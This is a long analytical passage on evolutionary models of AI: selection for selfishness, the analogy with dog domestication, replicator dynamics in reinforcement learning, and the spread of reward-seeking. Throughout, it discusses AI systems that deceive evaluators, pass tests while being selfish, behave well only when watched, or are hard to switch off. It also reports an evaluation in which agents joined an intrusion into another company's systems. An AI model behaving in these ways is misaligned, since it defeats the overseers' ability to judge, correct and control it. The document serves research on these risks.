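Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that AI development meets all of Lewontin's conditions. AI systems differ, developers build new ones from old ones or imitate a competitor's, and some systems spread much further than others. He added that natural selection usually produces selfishness, and that altruism evolves only in special circumstances, such as among relatives or where others repay it. He expected those circumstances to be missing once AI systems surpass people at everything. Selfishness here means behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything.

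The argument is more convincing in a scenario where no AI system escapes or plots. Suppose two companies let AI agents run their businesses. One tells its agent never to break the law, and the other tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has all the options of the first and some extra ones, so where enforcement is weak it will tend to earn more, and other companies will copy it. Likewise, an agent that is awkward to switch off will stay in use longer than one that is easy to switch off. In both cases people are making ordinary commercial decisions, not trying to breed selfish machines. One careful developer can't prevent this, because the argument is about which systems spread, not which ones someone manages to build.

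Hendrycks also points out that AI generations can be very short, so selection could do in years what takes biology millennia.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Their main example is the dog. Dogs vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, so they meet the conditions as well as wolves do. Yet breeders have made most dogs meek and obedient, because a dog that attacks people is usually not allowed to breed. Lewontin's conditions establish that selection is happening, but its direction depends on who or what does the selecting.

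Biologists usually call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard AI is still domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop, release and withdraw. Boudry and Friederich think Hendrycks switches between two meanings of "natural selection". In their view, he shows that AI meets the broad definition, which includes breeding, but then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection in the wild.

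They add that AI evolution is untypical in other ways. Engineers make large, planned changes, while biological evolution mostly makes small, unplanned ones, and companies borrow from each other, which mixes family lines. The borrowing seems a weaker objection than the planning, because if companies copy whatever succeeds, selection still operates, but on the borrowed traits instead of the family lines.

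Hendrycks replies that competition will override what people want. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power are competitive industries that became safer because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. Boudry (2025), in a blog post also called *The Selfish Machine*, extends this to rivalry between states, arguing that a government may want a lethal weapon but not one that turns on its owner. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI is harder to regulate than reactors, since it can fail in many more ways and its makers often can't explain its behaviour. They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean safe, as people have bred some dogs to fight.

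Boudry and Friederich are right that meeting the conditions for selection does not logically determine the sign of the payoff gap, just as writing down the Love Equation did not. But their reply depends on breeders being able to see the trait they select for. They quote Darwin's remark that man "can act only on external and visible characters", which applies uncomfortably well to AI, because developers mostly see how a system behaves in tests, while a breeder can see that a dog bites.

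They do consider the possibility that an AI system hides its selfishness from the people selecting it. They answer that a system with a motive to hide selfishness must already be selfish, so the objection assumes what it should explain. That answer works against the idea that machines scheme, but not against selection for passing tests, which requires no motive.

Eicher simulates that simpler case in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026). Each simulated model holds a set of "beliefs", and each belief has one number for its effect on an alignment test and another for its real value to the world. Models with better test results leave more descendants. A belief counts as deceptive if it improves the test result but has negative real value. When the two numbers are unrelated, the share of deceptive beliefs rises from 25% to an average of 35% after selection.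 When they match perfectly, deceptive beliefs disappear. Stronger selection on the test mainly gets the population to its final share of deceptive beliefs faster, and that share stays between 19% and 21%.

In a second version, beliefs come from three clusters, one of them deceptive. With 10% of beliefs drawn from the deceptive cluster, 32% were deceptive at the end. The count may overstate that increase, because some beliefs from the neutral cluster have slightly negative value and are also counted as deceptive. The beliefs are random numbers and no language model was involved, so the simulation shows only that people can breed deception by accident. That is enough to refute the idea that human control over reproduction guarantees the traits people want.

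### How hard to punish

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, by Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao of MIT, includes a small model of domestication that helps to locate the disagreement. People reduce the reproduction of any AI system they judge to be self-directed by a fraction $\pi$, and they misjudge a system with probability $\epsilon$. A compliant system really helps people, at a cost $c$. A display system pays $c_D$ to look helpful and always passes. Relative to a self-directed system that nobody penalizes, the growth factors are

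$$\text{self-directed: } 1-(1-\epsilon)\pi, \qquad \text{compliant: } (1-c)(1-\epsilon\pi), \qquad \text{display: } 1-c_D.$$

Their example has $c = 0.10$, $\epsilon = 0.10$ and $c_D = 0.15$.

| Penalty | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Which type spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | Self-directed |
| 30% | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | Compliant |
| 90% | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | Display |

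Real compliance wins only if the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. Below that range, helping people lowers a system's payoff more than the punishment does. Above it, compliant systems lose so much from mistaken punishment that faking becomes the better strategy. The upper limit exists because people make mistakes. If $\epsilon$ were zero, compliance would beat faking at any penalty, as long as faking lowered the payoff more than helping did. If faking lowered it less, no penalty would work.

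Domestication can succeed, as Boudry and Friederich say, but whether it does depends on error rates and on how difficult faking is, and the example of dogs provides neither.

Boudry and Friederich agree with the other side that selfishness would be a serious danger if AI systems had "gone feral", meaning that they copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry calls Darwinian selection a proven way to produce selfish creatures, in software as well as in biology. Lo and Zhao estimate how fast domestication could wear off if people stopped controlling reproduction and no longer favoured helpful systems in any way. If helping reduces a system's growth by 5% per cycle, the size of a fully aligned line relative to a selfish line falls to about 8% of its starting value after 50 cycles, since $0.95^{50} \approx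 0.077$.

### Alignment as insurance

The main model in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* asks whether selection could favour helping people even without such penalties. It is unusually explicit about what plays each biological role:

| Role | In biology | Among AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Organism | A fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of a reference model |
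| Generation | Lifespan | One cycle of training and deployment, from months to a year |
| Offspring | Descendants | Instances carried into the next cycle |
| Type | Heritable behaviour | Policy, which designers make more or less heritable |
| Shared risk | Common environment | Failure of shared weights, data, hardware or infrastructure |
| Environment | Habitat | Markets, energy, hardware, law and people |

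Instances with the same policy form a lineage. Since an individual is an amount of computing power, a company that replaces a model with one twice as large doubles its "population" without running more copies. That is a reasonable way to measure how much AI there is, but it differs from counting agents.

In a normal cycle, a self-directed instance finances $m$ new instances. An aligned instance spends a fraction $c$ of its resources on a service to people and finances only $m(1-c)$. With probability $p$ per cycle, a shock such as a fault in the shared weights hits the whole lineage. Each instance then has $h_A$ offspring through the lineage's own ability to restore itself, plus $h_H$ more if people help. People help an aligned instance with probability $s$ and a self-directed one with probability $1-s$. If a share $f$ of the lineage's instances act in the aligned way, and people give no rewards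 in normal cycles, the lineage's growth rate is

$$I(f) = p\,\ln\bigl[h_A + (1-s)h_H + f(2s-1)h_H\bigr] + (1-p)\,\ln\bigl[m(1-cf)\bigr].$$

The logarithms are there because growth multiplies from cycle to cycle, so one disastrous cycle can undo many good ones. For example, with $p = 0.05$, $c = 0.10$, $m = 2$, $h_H = 1$, perfect targeting ($s = 1$) and no ability to self-restore ($h_A = 0$), a self-directed instance has 1.9 offspring on average and an aligned one has 1.76. But an entirely self-directed lineage has no offspring in its first shock and dies out. Having some aligned instances works like insurance, because the lineage grows more slowly in normal cycles but gets help from people in bad ones.

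Setting the derivative of $I$ to zero gives the share that selection favours:

$$f^* = \frac{p}{c} - (1-p)\,\frac{(1-s) + h_A/h_H}{2s-1},$$

or 0 if the formula gives a negative number and 1 if it gives more than 1. With perfect targeting and no ability to self-restore, this is $0.05/0.10 = 0.50$. If the lineage's own restoration capacity is 0.3 of the human one, the share is $0.50 - 0.95 \times 0.3 = 0.215$. Imperfect targeting reduces it quickly:

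| Targeting accuracy $s$ | No self-restoration | Self-restoration 0.3 of human capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 21.5% |
| 90% | 38% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 18% | 0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% |

Alignment therefore pays only while people can tell well enough which systems helped them, and while AI systems still need people.

That need can fade without any new technology. If people can provide only a fixed total amount of restoration, a growing AI population has to share it, and $h_H$ falls for each instance. If the ratio starts at 0.3, growth of about 75% in the AI population raises it to 0.53, and the favoured share reaches zero. Deliberate investment in backups has a more abrupt effect. In the example, an aligned instance gives up a tenth of its resources for human protection. If a lineage could get the same protection from its own backups for less than that, selection would favour spending nothing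 on people.

Targeting also requires effort from people. Lo and Zhao therefore apply selection to people as well, and find that if everyone benefits equally from aligned AI, those who don't check AI systems have the advantage. This part of the model assumes that people inherit the habit of checking, and it seems less applicable where companies and governments do most of the checking.

### Copies that share weights

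So far each instance has chosen its action independently, which is how a lineage can be 21.5% aligned in every cycle. In an appendix, Lo and Zhao look at the opposite extreme, where all instances of a lineage do the same thing in any given cycle and the lineage chooses alignment with probability $f$. For perfect targeting, the growth rate becomes

$$f\bigl[p\ln(h_H+h_A) + (1-p)\ln m(1-c)\bigr] + (1-f)\bigl[p\ln h_A + (1-p)\ln m\bigr].$$

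This is a straight line in $f$, so the best value is at one end, 0 or 1. Full alignment is best if

$$\frac{h_A}{h_H} \le \frac{1}{(1-c)^{-(1-p)/p}-1}.$$

For $p = 0.05$ and $c = 0.10$, the exponent is −19, $0.9^{-19}$ is about 7.40, and the limit is $1/6.40$, or about 0.16.

| Own restoration relative to human | Instances act independently | All instances act together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 100% |
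| 0.1 | 40.5% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 21.5% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 0% |

At a ratio of 0.3, whether there is some alignment or none depends on a technical assumption about independence. At a ratio of 0.1, the same assumption works in alignment's favour, with the favoured share rising from 40.5% to 100%, because a lineage that can't mix its behaviour must choose between full insurance and none.

Copies that share weights can still act differently, because they work for different users, follow different instructions and often include some randomness in their choices. For everyday conduct, such as how often an assistant takes a shortcut, these differences probably average out over a cycle of several months, so treating the copies as independent is a fair approximation. The appendix's assumption seems closer to the truth for a disposition that training gives to every copy. If one version of a model has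 learned to behave well only when it thinks someone is watching, all its copies have learned this, and they keep the disposition until the next version. People worry most about this kind of failure in very capable AI.

Agents that work as a team can also act together without having identical dispositions. Lo and Zhao mention a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part in an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The number alone doesn't show whether the agents acted independently. If each had joined independently with the same 58% chance, reruns would nearly always give between 650 and 750 participants. If the agents had followed each other, the number could vary much more, from almost none to almost all. Repeating such evaluations in a contained setting would help choose between the two versions of the model.

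Shared weights create a further problem for the insurance story. In the model, people can restore aligned instances and leave self-directed ones alone, but repairing shared weights restores every copy, whatever it did before. If help reaches both kinds equally, $s = 1/2$ and selection favours no alignment. People could still discriminate between lineages, for example by repairing only model families with a good record, but the formula for $f^*$ would not apply without changes because they would be targeting families rather than instances.

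### The choice of ranges and cycles

Selection may favour some alignment, but not enough for people to survive. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity helps the human population grow and self-directed activity harms it. If the benefit and harm per instance are equal and AI becomes very abundant, people survive only if more than half of AI activity is aligned. If instances act independently, aligned activity reaches exactly 50% even in the most favourable case above, which is just too little.

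For each of several scenarios, 400,000 random combinations of parameters were drawn to see how often the favoured share is large enough. In the baseline, the probability of a shock is between 0.1% and 5% per cycle, alignment uses between 2% and 50% of resources, and the share that people need is between 10% and 90%. Institutions direct help correctly between 50% and 100% of the time and misclassify up to 30% of instances. AI can't restore itself, and people give no rewards in normal cycles.

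The survival condition held in 2.4% of the baseline draws. Making shocks more frequent, targeting more accurate, alignment less burdensome or the required share smaller raised this to between 5.5% and 20.1%, depending on the change. Making all four changes together raised it to 99.7%. With a reward worth 20% of normal output, 36.4% of draws met the condition. A self-restoration capacity only a tenth as large as the human one removed all alignment in 95% of the baseline draws.

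A pessimist could quote the 2.4% and an optimist the 99.7% from the same model. Neither number is a probability that humanity survives, because nobody has measured the ranges. Lo and Zhao acknowledge this, describing their thresholds as "theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts".

They also note in a footnote that the favoured share depends on how one defines a generation. Suppose the risk of a shock is 5% a year and alignment costs 10% of resources in each cycle. With yearly cycles, perfect targeting and no self-restoration, the favoured share is $p/c$, or 50%. If developers move to quarterly cycles, the risk per cycle drops to about 1.3%, and the share drops to 13%. If the cost per cycle also falls, so that it still adds up to 10% a year, the share stays near 49%. A modeler therefore has to know how the cost accumulates to interpret $p/c$.

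Selection may also be too slow to matter. With a self-restoration ratio of 0.3, a lineage at the favoured share of 21.5% grows only about 0.6% faster per cycle than one with no alignment. It takes about 109 cycles to double in size relative to that rival, which is 27 years even with a new cycle every three months. In three simulated cases that start after human control ends, the median time for a population to come close to its long-run share ranged from 600 to 2,200 cycles, or 300 to 1,100 years at two cycles a year. Markets, hardware and training methods are very unlikely to stay the same for that long.

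### Offspring that their parents design

An advantage this small also requires very faithful inheritance. Suppose that in each cycle 1% of the successors of the 21.5% lineage lose their alignment, perhaps because a new training method doesn't preserve it. The lineage then loses about 1% per cycle through faulty transmission and gains only 0.6% through selection, so it shrinks relative to its selfish rival. In the Price equation, the transmission term outweighs the selection term. In Lo and Zhao's model, designers determine how heritable a policy is, but the growth rates assume it passes on unchanged.

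Harris's model of self-designing AI makes no such assumption. It is an infinite tree of programs, each with its own probabilities of designing particular successors. People can't control these probabilities, but they do control fitness by deciding how much computing power a program's successors get. No program appears twice, so the population can't settle into a fixed mix as it can in many biological models.

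A program's own fitness is then a poor predictor of its long-run success. Suppose program A gets enough resources for three successors, but each of its descendants gets enough for only one. Program B and each of its descendants get enough for 1.5. After one generation A's line has size 3 and B's has size 1.5, but by the third generation B's has grown to 3.4 while A's is still at 3. Harris calls the long-run growth factor of a program's descendants its lineage exponent, which is 1 for A and 1.5 for B.

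Faithful copying can restore the familiar result that selection raises fitness. Harris proves this for cases where fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, whose descendants are all copies too. Average fitness then approaches the highest value any program in the tree can reach or come close to. The locked copies preserve each success while other branches experiment, much as a company might keep an old version running while it tests a new one.

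Higher fitness is good for people only if they reward the right thing. In another of Harris's results, fitness is the sum of a program's real capability and its success at deceiving the people who evaluate it, and successors inherit the two independently. With locked copies and limited fitness, selection pushes both to their maximum, even if deception contributes little. If capability adds up to 10 units of fitness and deception up to 1, a population at 11 still displaces one at 10. This is a problem for domestication, because the breeder's own judgement creates the reward for deceiving the breeder. Harris suggests basing reproduction on objective tasks instead. Programs might still game those tasks, but they would gain nothing from deceiving human judges.

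The tree model leaves out much of what Boudry and Friederich emphasize, because its programs can't communicate, merge or borrow parts from other lineages. Even without borrowing, the growth formula works for a program's descendants but not for traits in general, because a program without a trait can design a successor that has it. Alignment is a trait, so an aligned system could start a very successful lineage in which hardly any member is aligned.

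## Checking whether training follows a replicator equation

A single training run changes the weights of one network, so it contains no lineages, but the network's behaviours still compete in a sense. In reinforcement learning, the network attempts a task many times, a grader gives each attempt a score called the reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. This looks a lot like selection if we treat possible answers as the types and their probabilities as the shares. For some learning rules the match is exact, which is the best argument for applying replicator equations to AI.

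### Learning rules that are replicator equations

The economists Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin made the connection in 1997 with a very simple learner. It picks action 1 with probability $p$ and action 2 otherwise, and the actions earn rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$ between 0 and 1. After each choice, the learner moves the probability of the action it chose towards 1, covering a fraction $\alpha R$ of the remaining distance, where $\alpha$ is small. So $p$ rises by $\alpha R_1(1-p)$ with probability $p$, and falls by $\alpha R_2\,p$ with probability $1-p$. The average change is

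$$p\,\alpha R_1(1-p) - (1-p)\,\alpha R_2\,p = \alpha\,p(1-p)\Delta, \qquad \Delta = R_1 - R_2.$$

That is the replicator equation with rewards as payoffs. Börgers and Sarin showed that the learner's path approaches the equation's solution as the learning steps get smaller.

Language models learn by a different rule, the policy gradient, which raises the probability of actions that earned more reward than expected. The network gives each action a score, $\theta_1$ or $\theta_2$, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so that $p = e^{\theta_1}/(e^{\theta_1}+e^{\theta_2})$. The expected reward is $pR_1 + (1-p)R_2$. Its slope is $p(1-p)\Delta$ in the direction of $\theta_1$ and $-p(1-p)\Delta$ in the direction of $\theta_2$. If each score moves at the rate of its slope, then

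$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\left(\frac{d\theta_1}{dt} - \frac{d\theta_2}{dt}\right) = 2p^2(1-p)^2\Delta.$$

This has an extra factor of $2p(1-p)$ compared with the replicator equation. The extra factor disappears in a variant called the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the scores. When $p$ is close to 0 or 1, even a large change in the scores hardly changes the probabilities, so the natural gradient takes larger steps there. In terms of the log-odds $\theta_1-\theta_2$, it divides the slope $p(1-p)\Delta$ by a quantity called the Fisher information, which here is also $p(1-p)$. The log-odds then rise at the constant rate $\Delta$, and

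$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\Delta.$$

The two rules always agree on the direction but can differ hugely in speed. The ordinary gradient is half as fast at $p = 0.5$ and about 50 times slower at $p = 0.01$. With a reward gap of 1, the better action needs this much time to reach a probability of 50%:

| Starting probability | Natural gradient (replicator) | Ordinary softmax gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 6.6 |
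| 1% | 4.6 | 54 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 506 |
| One in a million | 13.8 | about 500,000 |

Someone who uses a replicator equation to argue that training will amplify a very rare but dangerous trait is therefore relying on the middle column. Under the ordinary gradient, the same trait with the same advantage may stay very rare throughout a training run of realistic length.

With more than two actions, the replicator equation and the softmax gradient can even disagree about which action gains on another. Suppose three answers earn rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 and start with probabilities of 1%, 50% and 49%, so the average reward is 0.46. Under the replicator equation, the best answer initially grows at a relative rate of 0.54 and the second-best at 0.44, so the best answer gains on the second-best. Under the softmax gradient, the rates are about 0.006 and 0.22, so the second-best answer extends its lead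 because it started out more common. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates what the research group calls "rich-get-richer dynamics". It is part of the group's work on the alignment-relevant properties that a model already has when heavy reinforcement learning starts. Those properties matter under either rule, but much more under the softmax gradient.

Daniel Hennes and colleagues used this difference to design an algorithm in 2019. Their Neural Replicator Dynamics skips the softmax when computing the update, so each score moves by its action's advantage over the average, however common the action is. This restores the replicator equation in the simple case, and helps in games where an action that has nearly disappeared may become the best reply again. They had to modify the policy gradient to get this result, which is a reason not to assume that standard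 training follows the replicator equation. *The Replicator-Optimization Mechanism* (2026) appropriately claims a replicator form only for "some" softmax policy-gradient dynamics.

Practical methods differ from both rules. One common method for language models, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the network answer the same question several times and, in its original form, divides each answer's advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If only the choice between our two actions affects the reward, that standard deviation is $|\Delta|\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in a large group. Dividing the softmax rule by it gives, for a positive gap,

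$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\,[p(1-p)]^{3/2}.$$

Under GRPO, the size of the reward gap cancels out, so an action that earns slightly more spreads as fast as one that earns far more. An argument that depends on the size of an advantage could therefore fail, even though the same action wins.

### Many tasks and one set of weights

These derivations give each action its own score. In a large network, the same weights produce every answer to every question, so a training step on one task changes behaviour on others.

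Suppose a trait, such as flattering the user, has probability $p_k$ on task $k$ and changes the reward there by $\Delta_k$. Let $K_{jk}$ be the amount by which a step that promotes the trait on task $k$ also promotes it on task $j$. For small steps, the ordinary gradient gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \sum_k K_{jk}\,p_k(1-p_k)\,\Delta_k.$$

With one task and $K = 2$, this is the softmax rule again. Now take two tasks, commenting on people's poems and checking proofs, where flattery starts at 50% on both. It raises the reward by 1 for poems and lowers it by 0.2 for proofs. If $K$ is 2 within a task and 1 between tasks, the log-odds of flattery on proofs change at the rate

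$$1 \times 0.25 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.25 \times (-0.2) = 0.15.$$

Flattery spreads among proof-checking answers even though the grader punishes it there. Once nearly all comments on poems are flattering, $p(1-p)$ for that task is close to zero, so training on poems adds little more flattery to proof-checking, and the penalty can bring it back down. A modeler who looked only at proofs would predict the wrong direction at first, and one who measured flattery on proofs at the end of a short run could think the grader had rewarded it there.

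$K$ also depends on the network's history. In a replicator equation, two populations with the same shares and payoffs have the same future. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) shows how this can fail for networks. Copies of a model whose earlier rewards had depended on their answers later learned a new three-step task faster than their counterparts. The researchers described each copy by its starting answers and its Jacobian, the matrix that relates small changes in the weights to changes in the outputs. They then simulated 32 training updates from these two and tried swapping them between copies. The starting answers alone gave almost no advantage, while swapping the Jacobians reversed the predicted effect. So in this approximation the faster learning came from how a training step moved the answers, which a model that tracks only the frequency of a behaviour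 leaves out.

### Behaviour that training never samples

In a replicator equation, a fitter type can grow from any positive share of the population, but actual training can reward only what the network tries. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* likewise argues that exploration determines which motivations the reward function evaluates.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports over 100 million rollouts, or complete attempts at a task, in four weeks of reinforcement learning for the open-weight model Beam. A behaviour that occurs once in a million rollouts would turn up about 100 times in 100 million. One that occurs once in 10 billion would have a 1% chance of turning up at all, so selection would almost certainly never act on it directly, however much reward it could earn.

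Behaviours that occur only rarely get an uneven training signal. If a method compares eight attempts at the same question and a behaviour has a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt, about 92% of the groups of eight do not contain it. Growth from such a low level depends partly on luck, as it did for a single mutant in Chassang's finite population.

### Traits that are not single actions

Graders score actions, but people who worry about misaligned AI mostly care about motives. The behavioral selection model of AI motivations is an attempt to extend the selection argument to motives. It concerns cognitive patterns. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) quotes the model's definition of a cognitive pattern as any "computation within the AI that influences the AI's actions". A pattern's influence is how differently the AI would have acted without it. The model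 predicts that a pattern gains influence to the extent that it leads to behaviour that causes the pattern to be selected, and that the outcome also depends on how likely the pattern was before training. The term "motivation" summarizes which actions the system tends to take, and needn't refer to any particular mechanism in the network.

The mathematics of this extension is easy if we let whole ways of answering follow a replicator equation. Let $x_i$ be the share of answers of type $i$, $R_i$ their expected reward and $\bar R$ the average reward, and set $T_i = 1$ if the type has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. The share of answers with the trait then changes at the rate

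$$\sum_i T_i\,x_i(R_i - \bar R) = \mathrm{Cov}(T, R),$$

which is the selection term of the Price equation. A covariance doesn't require that the trait itself earns anything. Suppose half of a network's answers include a check of the work and half don't. Checked answers are right 80% of the time and unchecked ones 40%. Checked answers also mention the grader 30% of the time and unchecked ones 10%, but mentioning the grader makes no difference to the result. Mentions begin at 20% of answers, and the covariance is $0.14 - 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.02$. They become more common until all answers include a check, and then stay at 30%. Someone who tracked mentions of the grader would see them rise by half and might conclude that training rewards the network for thinking about its grader, when it rewards checking.

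The opposite problem arises when several motives produce behaviour that always earns the same reward, because the replicator equation then keeps the ratios between them fixed at their starting values. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is only one of a family of motivations that are all maximally fit in training. Redwood adds that some techniques may make aligned motives nearly as fit. The equation's prediction would then depend almost entirely on the initial ratio of aligned to misaligned motives, which nobody has measured.

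### Human feedback as a game between two models

Other models simply assume the replicator equation. Mattsson (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)*, applies it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare two answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Two models each give either aligned or misaligned answers, and a human judge divides a reward of 1 between them. The payoffs to model 1 and model 2, in that order, are:

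| | Model 2 aligned | Model 2 misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 aligned | $a,\ b$ | $1-\epsilon,\ \epsilon$ |
| Model 1 misaligned | $\epsilon,\ 1-\epsilon$ | $c,\ d$ |

The judge prefers the aligned answer except when it makes an error, which happens at rate $\epsilon$. When both answers are of the same kind, $a$ and $b$ or $c$ and $d$ split the reward, so each pair adds up to 1. Mattsson points out that these comparisons also affect what the models learn. If both answers to a mathematics question are correct, the judge's choice can't reinforce correctness and will instead reinforce brevity, clarity or an authoritative tone.

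Let $p$ and $q$ be the shares of aligned answers from the two models. The replicator equation for model 1 is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\bigl[q(a-\epsilon) + (1-q)(1-\epsilon-c)\bigr],$$

and the one for model 2 has the same form. With a neutral judge, all four of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ are 0.5. If $\epsilon = 0.1$, the bracket is 0.4 whatever the other model does, so both models become aligned.

A judge biased against model 1 can change this. Suppose $a = 0.05$. Against an aligned rival, model 1 gets 0.05 if its answer is aligned and 0.1 if it is misaligned, because the judge mistakenly picks a misaligned answer over an aligned one more often than it picks model 1 when both answers are aligned. Mattsson concludes that when both $a$ and $c$ are below $\epsilon$, model 1 ends up misaligned and model 2 aligned.

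The payoff table doesn't quite support this conclusion. If $c$ is also 0.05, then $d$ is 0.95. Once model 1 is misaligned, model 2 gets 0.9 for aligned answers and 0.95 for misaligned ones, so it starts to drift too. Once model 2 is misaligned, model 1 does much better by being aligned, and the two models cycle forever. The end state that Mattsson describes requires the judge to be strongly biased between two aligned answers but not between two misaligned ones, for example with $a = 0.05$ and $c = 0.5$. The warning holds up better than the stated condition, because over a full cycle in my example model 1 averages about 6% aligned answers and model 2 about 94%.

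Nobody measured any of the five parameters. The assumption about bias also seems odd, because a judge who nearly always prefers model 2's answer when both are aligned still picks an aligned answer from model 1 over a misaligned one from model 2 in 90% of cases. A judge who likes model 2's style would probably be swayed by it even when model 2's answer is misaligned. And if both answers come from the same network, as they often do in practice, there aren't two populations.

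Mattsson chose replicator dynamics because they resemble the short-sighted steps of gradient descent and are widely used in evolutionary theory. In these models, the result depends far more on the payoff table than on the learning rule. Each model has only two strategies, so replacing the replicator equation with the softmax gradient changes how fast the shares move but not the direction, and a neutral judge still produces alignment.

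### Whether varied training favours reward-seeking

The reverse is true of a toy model in *Physics of RL*, a 2026 blog post about reward-seekers. These are models that habitually reason about wanting reward and act accordingly. The post classifies each rollout as reward-seeking or not. Let $z$ be the probability of a reward-seeking rollout, $x$ the average reward of such rollouts (the reward-seeking skill) and $y$ the average reward of the others (the local skill). The expected reward is $zx + (1-z)y$.

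All three quantities change during training. Each skill improves faster the more often the network uses it, and both can eventually reach the maximum, so a network can do the task perfectly with or without thinking about reward. The simplest equations with these features are

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = z(1-z)(x-y), \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = \alpha_x\,z\,x(1-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = \alpha_y(1-z)\,y(1-y).$$

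The first is a replicator equation whose payoffs are themselves learning. The constants $\alpha_x$ and $\alpha_y$ are what the author calls learnabilities.

Reward-seeking has to spread before $y$ catches up with $x$. Suppose it is very rare at first but works well, with $x = 0.8$ and $y = 0.2$. As long as it stays rare, $x$ hardly changes while $y$ climbs. By the time $y$ catches up, the odds of reward-seeking have multiplied by $e^{0.83/\alpha_y}$, which is 2.3 if $\alpha_y = 1$ and about 4,100 if $\alpha_y = 0.1$. If one rollout in 10,000 is reward-seeking at the start, the share grows to about 0.02% in the first case and 29% in the second. What happens after that depends on whether reward-seeking's own skill improves fast enough.

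Training on more environments can have the same effect as slower local learning. Suppose the network trains on $N$ environments in parallel, and a tendency to think about reward transfers fully between them, while skills specific to one environment don't help in the others. Each step in any environment then promotes reward-seeking in all of them, so its log-odds rise $N$ times as fast, while local skills improve no faster than before. Ten environments with $\alpha_y = 1$ are as favourable to reward-seeking as one with $\alpha_y = 0.1$. The author's main hypothesis is therefore that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

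The number of environments this takes depends on the learning rule. Suppose the advantage $x - y$, added up over the time it takes local skill to catch up, is 1 in each environment. The number of environments needed to bring reward-seeking to 50% is then the same as the time in the earlier table. If one rollout in a million is reward-seeking at first, the replicator equation requires about 14 environments and the softmax gradient about 500,000. Under the softmax gradient, the required number is roughly inversely proportional to the starting probability, which gives a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. The author reports approximately such a line from simulations. Under the replicator equation, the required number grows only with the logarithm of the starting odds against reward-seeking, so the line would flatten. Both rules predict that variety favours reward-seeking, but this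 is a concern for almost any training programme under the replicator equation and only for enormous ones under the softmax gradient.

The author also simulated up to 10,000 varied environments, with more transfer between similar ones. The pattern persisted as long as reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as direct skills. Most of the argument depends on these two conditions, which the model assumes. The author acknowledges this and lists other unrealistic assumptions: getting better at a task in one way has no effect on doing it the other way, transfers add up, every rollout is either reward-seeking or not, and a single number captures reward-seeking. One suggested change would let reward-seekers benefit from local skill as it develops, which would make reward-seeking easier to reach. A reader objected that the model includes no penalty for learning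 a skill. With one, a strategy that does well everywhere might win because it would incur a smaller penalty than many separate tricks, but reward-seeking that merely relies on local skill might not be worth learning.

The author thinks that analysing existing training runs would be "hopelessly difficult" and proposes building small test cases from language models instead. Researchers would fine-tune a model so that reasoning about reward helps it on some tasks, and raise the initial frequency of such reasoning so that it appears within a modest amount of training. They would then train on one environment at a time and check whether the frequency follows an S-shaped curve, whether it rises faster when the reasoning gives a larger advantage, and how far the reasoning spreads to environments not used in training. Finally, they would train on several environments together and check whether a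 lower initial frequency is enough.

The replicator equation and the softmax gradient both produce an S-shaped curve, so the shape alone wouldn't settle which one applies, and the timing is more informative. With a constant reward gap, the replicator equation takes about as long to go from 1% to 10% as from 10% to 50%, while the softmax gradient takes about seven times as long for the first stretch as for the second.

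Existing experiments mostly address a related question, whether reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking at all. A July 2026 paper by Apollo Research and OpenAI, listed in Apollo's *A Science of Scheming*, found that it does. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training, taught each that its grader and someone else, such as its users, wanted different things, and tested which it followed. Later versions followed the grader more. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways for these results to count for or against the variety hypothesis, but they do suggest that selection on reward doesn't automatically produce reward-seeking.

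### Splitting a trait's change into training pressures

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and six co-authors from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research proposed a more general approach. Their paper, *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, introduces trait selection decomposition, a formal framework for describing quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more or less common. They report verifying it empirically across training pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

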